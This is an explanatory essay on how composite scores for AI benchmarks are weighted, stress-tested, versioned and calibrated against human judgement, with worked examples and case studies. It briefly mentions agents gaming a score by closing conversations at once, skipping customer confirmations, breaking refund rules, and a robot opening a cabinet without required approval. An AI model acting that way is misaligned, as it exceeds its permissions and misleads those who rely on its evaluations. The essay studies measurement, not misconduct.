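Fourati and Reynolds are right that the ordinary average can hide a serious gap, but no formula can determine how general a system with no long-term memory is. The definition of AGI hardly needs a formula, because with any positive weights a system reaches 100% only if it gets full marks in all ten domains. The weights affect only scores below 100%, such as GPT-5's 57%, which people are tempted to read as 57% of the way to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues also publish the score for each domain, which supports the better claim that GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage.

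### Estimating a common scale

Epoch AI avoids choosing weights by hand. Its Capabilities Index places models and benchmarks on the same scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The method adapts item response theory, treating each benchmark as if it were a single question. In a simple version with no allowance for guessing, a model's expected score is 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability.

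Suppose the sharpness a in the formula for single questions is 1, model A scores 88% on a benchmark with difficulty 0, and model B scores 50% on one with difficulty 3. A's capability is then about 2 and B's is 3, so B is stronger despite its lower score. An ordinary average of whatever results exist would rank A above B. The method can estimate the difficulties because other models have scores on both benchmarks, and it can compare models from different years even when the old benchmarks have become too easy.

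The estimates have no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). A model at 170 is therefore as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but readers can't tell from the score what the model can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts this scale with METR's time horizon, which is measured in hours of human work. Epoch AI can combine many more benchmarks because it doesn't tie them to a quantity like hours of work, but its index is harder to interpret.

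Some evidence suggests that conclusions from the index don't depend on its details. *Frontier Lag* used it to measure how far the models tested in academic papers trail the best ones available, then repeated the analysis with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and with an index by Artificial Analysis that covered only 55% of the papers. The direction of the main result stayed the same. This is reassuring for a broad trend, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a model scoring 152 is better than one scoring 150.

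The method also assumes that the benchmarks mostly reflect one capability. This is a plausible approximation for coding, mathematics and knowledge tests, which tend to correlate, partly because of model size. But the method would be a bad way to build the customer-service score. If more capable agents don't follow the rules more often, it would give compliance almost no weight, as a benchmark that barely separates good agents from bad ones.

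### The case for simple weights

Dawes makes the strongest case for using weights that nobody has optimised. He calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are fitted to the outcome it is meant to predict, and "improper" if they are equal, intuitive or even random. He compared such sums with expert judgement in several studies. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the actual outcomes.

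| Outcome | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of 861 psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 students, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades of the same students, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

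Dawes and a colleague chose the size of each weight at random but made sure that each component counted in the right direction. The resulting sums beat the average judge in all four rows. Equal weights did better still, and in three rows they also beat fitted weights.

Fitted weights clearly beat equal weights for the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 cases for each of the 11 components. The data on students' grades had only nine cases per component. Dawes estimates that fitting needs 15 to 20 cases per component before it beats equal weights, because with fewer it picks up too many chance patterns in the sample. The customer-service team would need to have measured the real-world service of 45 to 60 agents, but it has measured only three.

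Small errors in the weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same components often agree. If X and Y are standardised measures with correlation r, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

This is 0.80 if X and Y are unrelated, as Dawes notes, and 0.93 if r = 0.5. When the outcome is noisy, as it is in all four rows, the difference between good and perfect weights is small compared with everything else that affects the result.

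The argument holds only under certain conditions, most of which Dawes states. Someone who knows the subject must choose the components. A higher value of each must predict a better outcome whatever the values of the others, and the components must be standardised first, since adding raw exam scores to grade averages would be meaningless. The components also should not be negatively correlated. In the formula above, the correlation between the two sums falls to zero at r = −0.8 and is negative below that. For P, Q and R, completion and compliance have a correlation of almost −1, so doubling the weight on completion gives nearly the opposite ranking to doubling the weight on compliance.

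The customer-service score also fails the condition about direction. More efficiency is better only until an agent starts saving steps by not asking customers to confirm what they want. So Dawes's results support the team's decision not to fit weights to three agents, but they don't support its ranking of them.

Even when all the conditions hold, first place can change. Suppose two totals have a correlation of 0.98 across 40 agents. Predicting an agent's position on one total from its position on the other still leaves a typical error of around √(1 − 0.98²) = 0.2 standard deviations. A difference of that size won't turn an average agent into the best one, but it can easily swap two leading agents that are 0.1 standard deviations apart. Small changes in the weights sometimes swapped the leaders on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

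Dawes considers correlation the right test because most decisions involve picking the better options from a set. The argument is convincing for a university that admits 20 students, since a few swaps near the cut-off do little harm, but less so for a leaderboard whose readers look mainly at the top entry.

In his best-known example, the choice of weights turned out to matter little. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted bullets that stopped people more effectively, while opponents feared worse injuries. Researchers asked the policymakers what mattered and had ballistics experts rate the bullets for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. They weighted the three equally because the policymakers couldn't agree on anything else. The winning bullet was better than the standard one on all three, so it would have outscored the standard one under any positive weights. The customer-service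 team's ranking does depend on the weights, because each of its agents beats each of the others on at least one component.

### Weights as exchange rates

If no agent is best at everything, the team has to decide how much of one component is worth a given amount of another. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that the weights in a sum always express such exchange rates, whatever the people who set them intended. For instance, the team's original weights make 10 points of compliance worth 6 points of completion, though nobody chose that rate deliberately.

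Translation researchers have long stated such rates openly. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in machine translations. The researchers gave a minor error 1 penalty point, a major error 5, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a passage that hardly counted as a translation 25. One major error therefore counted as much as five minor ones or 50 minor punctuation errors. They chose 5 from a range of 1 to 10 partly because it kept the ranking of systems stable when they resampled the passages. Stability is useful, but only asking readers can show whether they would accept five minor errors to avoid a major one.

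Munda and Nardo recommend deriving the weights directly from the trade-offs reviewers would accept. The team describes two agents that differ on only two components and adjusts one value until the reviewers consider the agents equally good. Each answer gives one equation relating the two components' weights. With n components, n − 1 answers and the rule that the weights add up to 1 determine all the weights.

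Suppose that the reviewers consider losing 10 points of compliance as bad as losing 20 points of completion. Then

10 × compliance weight = 20 × completion weight,

so compliance must have twice the weight of completion. If efficiency gets 0.1, the other two share 0.9, which gives 0.3 for completion and 0.6 for compliance. The scores are now:

| System | Completion × 0.3 | Compliance × 0.6 | Efficiency × 0.1 | Total |
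|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.210 | 0.570 | 0.070 | 0.850 |
| R | 0.234 | 0.480 | 0.075 | 0.789 |
| P | 0.270 | 0.360 | 0.080 | 0.710 |

The weight for efficiency also means that 30 points of efficiency count as much as 10 points of completion. The team should ask the reviewers whether they agree.

The reviewers don't have to agree on an exact rate. If efficiency keeps its weight of 0.1, Q leads whenever 10 points of compliance are worth more than about 6.2 points of completion. One reviewer might say they are worth 10 points and another 30, but both would choose Q. Reviewers can agree much more easily on whether the value is above 6.2 than on whether the weight should be 0.55 or 0.60.

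Munda and Nardo say that the method doesn't work if the scores are uncertain, which would rule out nearly every benchmark. That seems too strict, because the team can ask reviewers about imaginary agents whose scores are known exactly. A more serious problem is that a weighted sum applies the same trade-off at every level. Reviewers might accept a 10-point drop in compliance for a 20-point gain in completion if compliance falls from 95% to 85%, but not if it falls from 70% to 60%. The team should ask about trade-offs at several levels. If the answers differ a lot, no set of weights is right, and the team needs a pass mark.

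Suppose the shop requires compliance of at least 0.75. P has 0.60, so it is excluded however many requests it resolves. The shop still has to choose between R and Q, and that choice depends on the weights. R leads 0.780 to 0.775 with the original weights, but Q leads 0.850 to 0.789 with the reviewers' weights.

The shop must also decide whether the pass mark applies to the measured rate or the true one. R kept the rules in 80 of 100 cases, so its true rate could plausibly be from 71% to 87%. If the shop wants to be 95% confident that an agent's true rate is at least 75%, only Q passes.

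## Publishing a provisional weighted score

The customer-service team may want to publish a score before it has asked reviewers about trade-offs or run a trial at the shop. If it labels the score provisional, it also needs to state what people may use the score for and how it plans to test or replace the weights. Otherwise, readers who see "P 0.790, Q 0.775 (provisional)" will still conclude that P is the better agent, because they can't tell what might be wrong with the numbers or when anyone will find out.

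### When an untested total is good enough

An untested total is defensible if it meets four conditions. The first is that the decision based on it must be reversible. If a shop uses the score to choose which agents to try under supervision, it loses little if the weights are wrong, because it can swap agents the following week. But if it uses the score to let an agent pay refunds without approval, it may never get the money back.

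The components must also be valid. If a fifth of P's recorded resolutions never happened, no choice of weights will fix the score. The team must publish the components beside the total so that readers can apply their own weights, and sometimes readers will find something the team missed.

Next, the conclusion must hold under any weights that a reasonable person might propose. If it does, it hardly matters that nobody has tested the weights in the formula. The team should decide which weights count as reasonable before it sees the results. Otherwise, it may be tempted to limit the range to weights that make its preferred agent win.

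Finally, the team must give a date and a method for replacing the weights, even if the conclusion doesn't depend on them for the agents tested so far. A new agent with different strengths, or a developer who tunes an agent to the formula, could change that. The team should also say what it will do if it misses the date. The simplest option is to withdraw the total and keep publishing the components.

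### Testing the ranking of P, Q and R

A sensitivity analysis recalculates a result under other choices that its makers could reasonably have made. The easiest place to start is a single weight. If efficiency keeps its weight of 0.2 and compliance has weight c, completion gets 0.8 − c, and the scores are

P = 0.880 − 0.30c, R = 0.774 + 0.02c, Q = 0.700 + 0.25c.

P and Q tie when 0.18 = 0.55c, so the compliance weight c is about 0.327. At that weight, P and Q score 0.782 and R scores 0.781. The team chose a weight of 0.30, so P loses first place to Q if the weight rises by 0.03. At the tie, 10 points of compliance count as much as 6.9 points of completion, and the team can ask the shop whether it agrees with that trade-off.

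The team should then vary all the weights at once. It can draw three random weights by cutting the interval from 0 to 1 at two random points and using the lengths of the three pieces. This makes every set of weights equally likely. P leads in about 50% of those sets, Q in 48% and R in 2%.

The team then repeats the exercise with other scales and another formula. Scales are easy to overlook because they don't look like weights, but they also change how much each test counts. For example, results on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, are Elo ratings, which come from comparing models' work in pairs. The company subtracts 500 from each rating and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points then counts as much as 5 percentage points on a test with the same weight. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would count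 as much as 10 percentage points.

Finally, the team varies the cases. It draws 100 at random from its own 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps the three agents' results on each case together, recalculates the scores, and repeats the whole process a few thousand times.

| What the team varies | P leads | Q leads | R leads |
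|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, weighted sum | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Only weights with completion first, compliance second, efficiency last | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| All weights, after rescaling each component from 0 (lowest agent) to 1 (highest) | 74% | 24% | 3% |
| All weights, geometric mean | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| Cases only, original weights and formula | 49% | 22% | 29% |

The percentages are rounded. Those in the last row are approximate, because they are calculated as if efficiency were fixed and successes and breaches were unrelated, both within an agent and between agents.

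These figures are shares of possible weights, not probabilities that P is the best agent. The weights behind the 50% include some that nobody would defend, such as 0.9 for efficiency. The second row is more informative because it covers only the weights that fit the team's one argument for its choice, which was that completion matters most, compliance next and efficiency least. A third of those weights put Q first.

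The choice of formula also affects the ranking. With the geometric mean and efficiency weighted at 0.2, P leads only while compliance weighs less than 0.296, and R leads from there to 0.358. The mix of cases affects the ranking too. Q overtakes P even with the original weights once the cases match the shop's log.

So the team can't publish the claim that P gives the best service. It can publish the components and say that the choice between P and Q depends on how much the shop cares about broken rules. It can also publish the narrower claim that Q resolved more of these requests within the rules than P did. It shouldn't advise shops to ignore R, because although R rarely leads when only the weights change, it leads in almost three out of ten resamples.

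With many systems, listing which ones lead is not enough. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 158 benchmarks by a composite of how well they separate models, how far they are from saturation and how widely the developers of strong models report them. One part of the formula ignores differences between models' scores that fall below a cut-off. When Zhu and colleagues varied this cut-off from 0.5% to 5% of the observed range, the rank correlation with the original list stayed between 0.958 and 1, and nine or ten of the top ten benchmarks stayed in the top ten. Reporting both results is good practice, since a high correlation over 158 benchmarks is weak evidence that the top of the list is stable.

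Zhu and colleagues also calculate the three main weights from the data to avoid subjective bias. The weights are all between 31% and 36%, so equal weights would have been nearly the same. But they still chose other numbers in the formula, such as an 80:20 split between how hard a benchmark is now and how hard they project it to be in 30 days. Calculating some weights from data doesn't remove the need to vary the constants that people chose.

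### EmbodiedGovBench: untested weights, openly admitted

In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark for whether robots remain under control. It tests, for example, whether a robot uses only the abilities it has permission to use, recovers safely from failures, responds to human intervention and keeps a complete record of its actions. The benchmark sorts 18 measures into four families, then takes a weighted average of the measures in each family, and then of the four family scores. Qin and colleagues say plainly that they have not calibrated the 22 weights empirically. They offer three considerations in defence of the weights.

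Qin and colleagues call equal weights a neutral default, but their grouping of the measures favours some of the benchmark's seven dimensions over others. Unauthorised use of abilities is the only dimension in its family, so it gets 25% of the total. The dimension covering whether a robot's policies still work in a new setting has only one of the five measures in its family, so it gets 5%. An improvement in the first would therefore raise a robot's total score five times as much as an equal improvement in the second, and they give no reason for the difference.

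They also publish a score for each dimension beside the total, which lets readers who dislike the weights ignore them. The separate scores don't justify the total, though, and they don't help readers who look only at the total.

Finally, they propose that future studies compare the rankings under at least three sets of weights and report any reversals. This is the right kind of test, but they don't set a date for it, and three sets may be too few. If the customer-service team tried compliance weights of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 with efficiency at 0.2, P would win every time, and the team would not learn that the order changes at 0.327. The team can find that point reliably with one line of algebra.

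The benchmark's formula also conflicts with its own principle that scoring should penalise violations, not average them away. In a worked example, a kitchen robot looking for a mug opens a cabinet without the supervisor's approval it needs. Qin and colleagues give it 0.58 for the family of metrics that covers permissions and 0.6 for the completeness of its record. If it scored perfectly on everything else, its total would be about 0.88. A reader who saw only that total probably wouldn't guess that the robot had done something forbidden.

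EmbodiedGovBench therefore meets the condition on publishing components, but not those on stability and a replacement date. The paper is more candid than many benchmark papers, but for now it supports using the separate scores and not the total.

### StoreBench: a ranking that weights can barely change

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) has models run a simulated online clothes shop, usually for 30 to 45 days. The score gives a weight of 0.7 to growth in the shop's net assets (business), 0.2 to shipping orders on time and handling returns (reliability), and 0.1 to the share of the shop's working periods that the model attended (continuity). Every model got full marks for continuity, as did the human experts hired for comparison.

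| | Business | Reliability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.944 | 0.708 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 |

Raghuvanshi and colleagues recalculated the models' totals with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and again with business alone. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swapped ranks, and they did so when reliability had more weight.

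The component scores support a stronger conclusion than this test does. The top four models are in the same order on business as on reliability, so no positive weights could rearrange them. Muse Spark 1.2 stays last for the same reason. The only two models that can swap are the two that did, and with continuity weighted at 0.1, they swap once the weight on reliability exceeds about 0.31. If one system is at least as good as another on every component, no positive weights can rank it lower, so this is worth checking before trying random weights.

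The humans' lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, depends entirely on reliability and disappears if the weight on reliability falls below about 0.13. On the business component alone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads by 0.614 to 0.599. The sensitivity table omits the humans, so readers have to calculate this from the components.

The choice of tasks matters more than the weights, even for the top two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beats Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.15 on a task about routine operations and by 0.22 on one about rebuilding the shop. Without those two tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 would lead by about 0.001 on the average of the other nine. Raghuvanshi and colleagues are right that the ranking of models is stable under other weights, but this doesn't show that it would be stable under other tasks.

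### CogArena: deciding which sessions count

The weights in *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) matter less than the treatment of unfinished work. Four models took part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser, ten times each. The total score gives 0.15 to completing the experiment, 0.35 to accuracy, and 0.50 to behaving as people typically do, for instance by cooperating with a partner who has just cooperated. The models ranked in the same order under three other sets of weights, including one that ignores completion and accuracy.

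Many sessions ended too early to show whether the model behaved like a person. Fernandez and colleagues therefore also calculated averages over the "measurable" sessions, which had enough data to test at least half of the expected patterns, weighted by importance.

| Model | All sessions | Measurable sessions only | Measurable sessions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-flash-preview | 58.6 | 58.7 | 96 |
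| kimi-k2.5 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 76 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 36.1 | 45.7 | 63 |
| qwen3-vl-235b-instruct | 26.4 | 48.3 | 41 |

The Qwen model gains 22 points and moves from fourth place to third. This is because the averages over all sessions include a zero for human-like behaviour for any session in which no pattern could be tested, so a model that gives up early loses points for both completion and behaviour. Deciding which sessions to count is another way of setting weights, although it doesn't appear in the formula.

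The right average depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who wants an agent that finishes its work should count every session, while someone who wants to know whether models behave like people should count only the measurable ones. However, the Qwen model had no measurable session in three of the ten experiments, so its average over measurable sessions covers a different set of tasks. The Gemini model leads on both averages, so that result can be published without further explanation.

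Anyone who publishes a total should also publish a reference point, because readers need one to make sense of the total. Fernandez and colleagues ran a script that presses random keys. It scored 31.3, more than the Qwen model did over all sessions, because the script always reaches the end. In the customer-service benchmark, an agent that closes every conversation at once would resolve nothing, but it would take almost no steps, and it would break no rules unless one of them forbids this. It could score up to 0.50, which makes P's 0.79 less impressive.

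### Why a score needs a version number

A provisional score is meant to change, and each change breaks comparisons with earlier scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index in June, it upgraded three benchmarks, removed one and changed the weights. Two more versions followed in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.2. On version 4.3, it gave them 53 and 47, a 6-point gap. A reader who didn't know the version had changed might think OpenAI had improved GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

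The order can change as well. Claude Fable 5.1 led version 4.2, with GPT-6 Astra second, but on version 4.3 the two models tied at 53. The weights of the main categories had stayed the same, but the company had replaced two benchmarks that together made up 15% of the total, and GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.1 on both new ones.

The company had good reasons for its changes. In version 4.2 it dropped a science test that had become saturated, and it doubled the weight of benchmarks with private questions or answers, from 20% to 40%, to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. It also says it had held back updates to keep the index stable while several major models came out. An index that never changed would eventually stop distinguishing between the best models, so publishers have to accept some breaks between versions.

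They can limit the damage by putting the version in the score's name, rescoring older systems whenever the formula changes, and not drawing one trend line through several versions. Version 5.0.1 of the index gives each of its four categories 25%; before that, coding and science each had 20%. Without rescored results for older models, readers couldn't tell how much of a gain came from better models and how much from the new formula.

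### What happens to the caveats

A sceptic could object that this care is wasted, because people quote the number and leave out the conditions. The objection is serious, and even a paper's own abstract can leave them out. *StoreBench* reports in its abstract that human experts outscored every model, with 0.708 against 0.700 for the best model. The paper later explains that the human figure uses one selected result for each combination of task and random seed, while the models' figures average three unselected attempts. An appendix adds that the human average falls to 0.656 if the earliest completed attempt is used each time, which is below both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers disclosed all of this, but people who read only the abstract will not know that the human lead depends on how the results were selected.

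General caveats are even less useful, because readers can't act on a warning that doesn't name a use to avoid. For example, the methodology page for the Intelligence Index warns that the index has limitations and may not apply directly to every use, then expresses confidence that no other metric is more useful for comparing language models.

The better answer is to publish something that is hard to quote misleadingly. One option is to replace exact scores with bands. P, Q and R all score between 0.7 and 0.8, so a table of bands would give no reason to prefer any of them. But two agents with nearly equal scores can fall in different bands. Bands also keep the formula's faults. The agent described earlier that resolves every request but breaks a rule in half of its cases would score 0.83 and be in a higher band than P, Q or R.

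The team could also publish the range of ranks each agent can take under reasonable weights. If all weights are allowed, P, Q and R can each rank anywhere from first to third, so nobody could use these ranges to name a winner in a headline.

Another option is to publish a profile beside the total, as Raschka does in his online gallery of language models, described in *aa intelligence index*. Each model's card shows its total on the Intelligence Index and, on a separate line, a profile of its results in knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks. He warns that the profile is his own summary and that readers should not use it to reconstruct the total. People can still copy the total without the profile, so this arrangement is safest when the total is reasonably stable.

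The ranking of P, Q and R is not stable, so the team should report the total in the accompanying documentation rather than in its headline table. If it were comparing 40 agents, the team could alphabetically list those that stay in the top ten under nearly all reasonable weights. That would help a shop decide which agents to try without suggesting that the score can be used to identify the best one.

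### A model disclosure statement

The team could publish the following statement with its documentation. The dates are invented, like the results.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Name | Customer-service score, version 0.1, 1 November 2026 |
| Status | Provisional. The team chose the weights by judgement and has not tested them. |
| Cases | 100 per agent: 60 questions about orders and 40 refund requests. The shop's own log has 30% questions and 70% refund requests. |
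| Not tested | Languages other than English, customers who try to trick the agent, politeness |
| Completion, compliance, efficiency | P: 0.90, 0.60, 0.80. Q: 0.70, 0.95, 0.70. R: 0.78, 0.80, 0.75. |
| Scoring checks | The team reread all 300 transcripts. Closing a request without resolving it counts as a failure. |
| Formula | 0.5 × completion + 0.3 × compliance + 0.2 × efficiency |
| Totals | P 0.790, R 0.780, Q 0.775. An agent that closes every conversation at once could score up to 0.50. |
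| Sensitivity | With efficiency at 0.2, Q replaces P in first place once compliance weighs more than 0.327. Over all possible weights, P leads in 50%, Q in 48% and R in 2%. With a geometric mean and the original weights, R leads. With the shop's mix of requests, Q scores 0.77 and P 0.72, if completion and efficiency don't depend on the kind of request. |
| What the results support | Q resolved at least 65% of these requests without breaking a rule, and P at most 60%. The results do not show which agent is best. |
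| Suitable use | Choosing agents for a trial in which staff approve every refund. All three qualify. |
| Unsuitable uses | Choosing an agent to deploy, letting an agent issue refunds without approval, advertising an agent as the best |
| Comparisons | Compare scores only within one version. The team will rescore all three agents whenever it changes the cases, scales, weights or formula. |
| Replacement | By 1 March 2027, the team will ask the shop's reviewers which trade-offs they accept, set new weights from their answers, and check the new score against reviewers' judgements of fresh transcripts. If it misses this date, it will withdraw the total and publish only the components. |

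## Calibrating against human judgement

The customer-service team has promised to check its score against people's judgements of fresh transcripts. Staff could read all 300 benchmark transcripts, but suppose the shop now tries out R, with staff approving every refund, and the trial produces thousands of conversations. To find out how often R keeps to the rules, the team uses a judge model, which is a language model that grades the outputs of other systems. Judge models make mistakes, so the team also asks people to label a sample of the conversations. These are called reference labels because the team treats them as correct when it checks the judge model. Calibration means using trusted labels like these to correct a score or to learn what its values mean.

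### Collecting the labels

The claim determines whose judgement counts. To claim that R follows the shop's rules, the team should get labels from staff who know and enforce those rules. To claim that customers are satisfied, it has to ask customers. The choice can change the result. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-evaluate machine translations, they ranked the systems quite differently from the crowd workers who had rated them earlier.

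The raters then need a written guide that says what to decide and what evidence to look at. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two faults in such guides. An instruction is ambiguous if it leaves out context that raters need, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. "Did the agent confirm the customer's identity?" is ambiguous if raters can't see whether the customer had logged in, and showing them the system log fixes this. "Was the refund reasonable?" is vague and needs a definition or examples. The team can find most of these faults by having two people label 20 transcripts with a draft of the guide and discuss every disagreement. If the rules are precise enough, the team could even get its labels by applying the written policy to each case.

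The simplest way to choose cases is to draw them at random from the trial. This works for R, which breaks rules often, but 200 random transcripts from Q would contain only about ten violations. If the judge model missed four of those ten, the true share of missed violations could be anywhere from 17% to 69%.

To find more violations, the team can label extra cases that the judge model has flagged, but it has to weight the results. Suppose the judge model flags 100 of Q's 2,000 transcripts and passes the other 1,900. Staff label all 100 flagged transcripts and find 60 violations. They also label 100 of the passed transcripts and find 2. Each labelled transcript in this second group represents 19 passed ones, so the judge model has missed about 38 of 98 violations, or 39%. Without the weights, the team would have calculated 2 out of 62 and concluded that the judge model misses only 3% of violations.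 The 39% depends on only two transcripts, so the team should label more of the passed ones.

At least two people should rate each transcript, and preferably three so that a majority can settle disagreements. They should work independently, without seeing each other's answers, the judge model's verdict or the agent's name. Otherwise, their agreement may only show that they copied each other.

### When raters disagree for good reason

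Raters sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as overlooking a message, but other disagreements remain after everyone has read the transcript carefully. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases of rating indeterminacy, where the criteria have several valid interpretations, so a rater may consider more than one answer correct.

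Suppose agents must confirm a customer's identity before discussing an order, and a customer has given the order number and postcode but no name. A rater might consider both "complied" and "broke the rule" reasonable, but most rating forms allow only one answer. If human raters tend to choose "broke the rule" when in doubt and the judge model tends to choose "complied", they will appear to disagree even if they interpret the case the same way.

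This can lead the team to pick the wrong judge model. Suppose that 80 of 100 transcripts are clear and 20 could go either way. Judge model A gets 76 of the clear ones right and happens to match the raters on all 20 doubtful ones, so it agrees with them 96% of the time. Judge model B gets all 80 clear ones right but makes the opposite choice from the raters on the doubtful ones, so it agrees only 80% of the time. The usual check favours A, although A made four real mistakes and B made none.

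Forced choices also hide ambiguity. If 60% of raters answer "complied" and 40% answer "broke the rule", the two groups may firmly disagree, or everyone may find both answers reasonable. In an earlier version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't reveal which is true. They propose letting raters tick every answer they find reasonable, or adding an option such as "maybe" for when both are. In the worst case from their experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method chose a judge model that performed 31% worse than the one chosen using such answers.

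In the earlier version, five judge models rated whether online comments were toxic, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of the human raters would accept that label. The human data contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many raters who did not choose "toxic" would also have accepted it. If none would, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the raters on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 30% would, the figures were 55% and 84%, so the data could not show which model was the better judge.

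Simulations in the same version suggest that the number of ratings matters even more than the form of the question. Going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge model more than any other change tested. One rating per item with a "maybe" option did as well as three forced choices, so a well-designed question also saved work.

The team can report the compliance rate as a range. Suppose that a majority of raters accept 146 of R's 200 transcripts and reject 54, but mark 12 of the accepted ones and 8 of the rejected ones as doubtful. Compliance is then 67% if all 20 doubtful cases count as violations and 77% if none do. No statistical correction can narrow this range. The shop has to decide what its rule requires, and then staff can relabel the 20 transcripts. If fraud staff and complaints staff still disagree because they care about different things, the team should publish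 both rates instead of averaging them.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose the shop has settled its rules and the totals are still 146 and 54 after relabelling. The judge model's verdicts on the same 200 transcripts are as follows.

| | Judge model accepts | Judge model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 139 | 7 | 146 |
| People reject | 21 | 33 | 54 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

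The judge model agrees with people on 139 + 33 = 172 transcripts, or 86%. That sounds good until one notices that a judge model that accepted everything would agree on 73%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and has the same scale as the statistic that Bean and colleagues used for their reviewers. It calculates chance agreement as if each side kept its own acceptance rate but assigned its verdicts at random:

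κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here, chance agreement is 0.73 × 0.80 + 0.27 × 0.20 = 0.638, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.638) / (1 − 0.638) = 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Bean and colleagues used a different statistic for their reviewers, which assumes that every answer is equally likely by chance and would give 0.72.

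A related version of kappa handles more than two raters. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models classify grading criteria as factual, procedural or normative. The models agreed 80% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 65% agreement, so kappa was only about 0.43.

Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on how common violations are. If only 5% of transcripts contained violations and the judge model judged transcripts with and without violations as accurately as before, agreement would rise to 93.5% and kappa would fall to 0.45, only because violations were rarer.

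The team should therefore also report the two error rates separately. The judge model wrongly rejects 7 of 146 compliant transcripts (5%) but misses 21 of 54 violations (39%). For a shop worried about improper refunds, the 39% miss rate matters much more than the 86% overall agreement.

The judge model also makes R look better than it is, because it accepts 21 violations and rejects only 7 compliant transcripts. A second person who disagreed with the reference labels on 14 transcripts in each direction would have the same 86% agreement but would get the correct compliance rate. So a total can be wrong even when the judge model agrees with the reference labels as often as a second person would.

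### Two ways to correct the pass rate

The judge model goes on to grade 2,000 further transcripts from R's trial and passes 82% of them. The usual 95% interval around this figure is

0.82 ± 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 2,000),

or about 80% to 84%. This interval covers only the luck of which transcripts happened to be in the sample. It treats every verdict as correct, so more transcripts would only make it narrower around the wrong number. With 200,000 transcripts and the same pass rate, it would run from 81.8% to 82.2%.

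One correction uses the judge model's sensitivity, the share of compliant transcripts that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of violations that it rejects. From the table, these are 139 / 146 = 0.952 and 33 / 54 = 0.611. A transcript can pass either because it is compliant and the judge model accepts it, or because it contains a violation that the judge model misses. If θ is the true compliance rate,

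pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

which is 0.431 / 0.563, or 76.6%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models.

The other correction, prediction-powered inference, needs no error rates. In the labelled sample, the judge model accepted 160 transcripts and people accepted 146, so it was too generous by 14 / 200, or 7 percentage points. Subtracting 7 from 82 gives 75%. To get the interval, count an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, and take the difference between the judge model's verdict and the people's for each labelled transcript. These differences have a variance of 0.135, so the interval is

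0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 2,000 + 0.135 / 200),

or about 70% to 80%. The second term under the root is about nine times as large as the first, so most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. Grading more transcripts automatically would hardly help.

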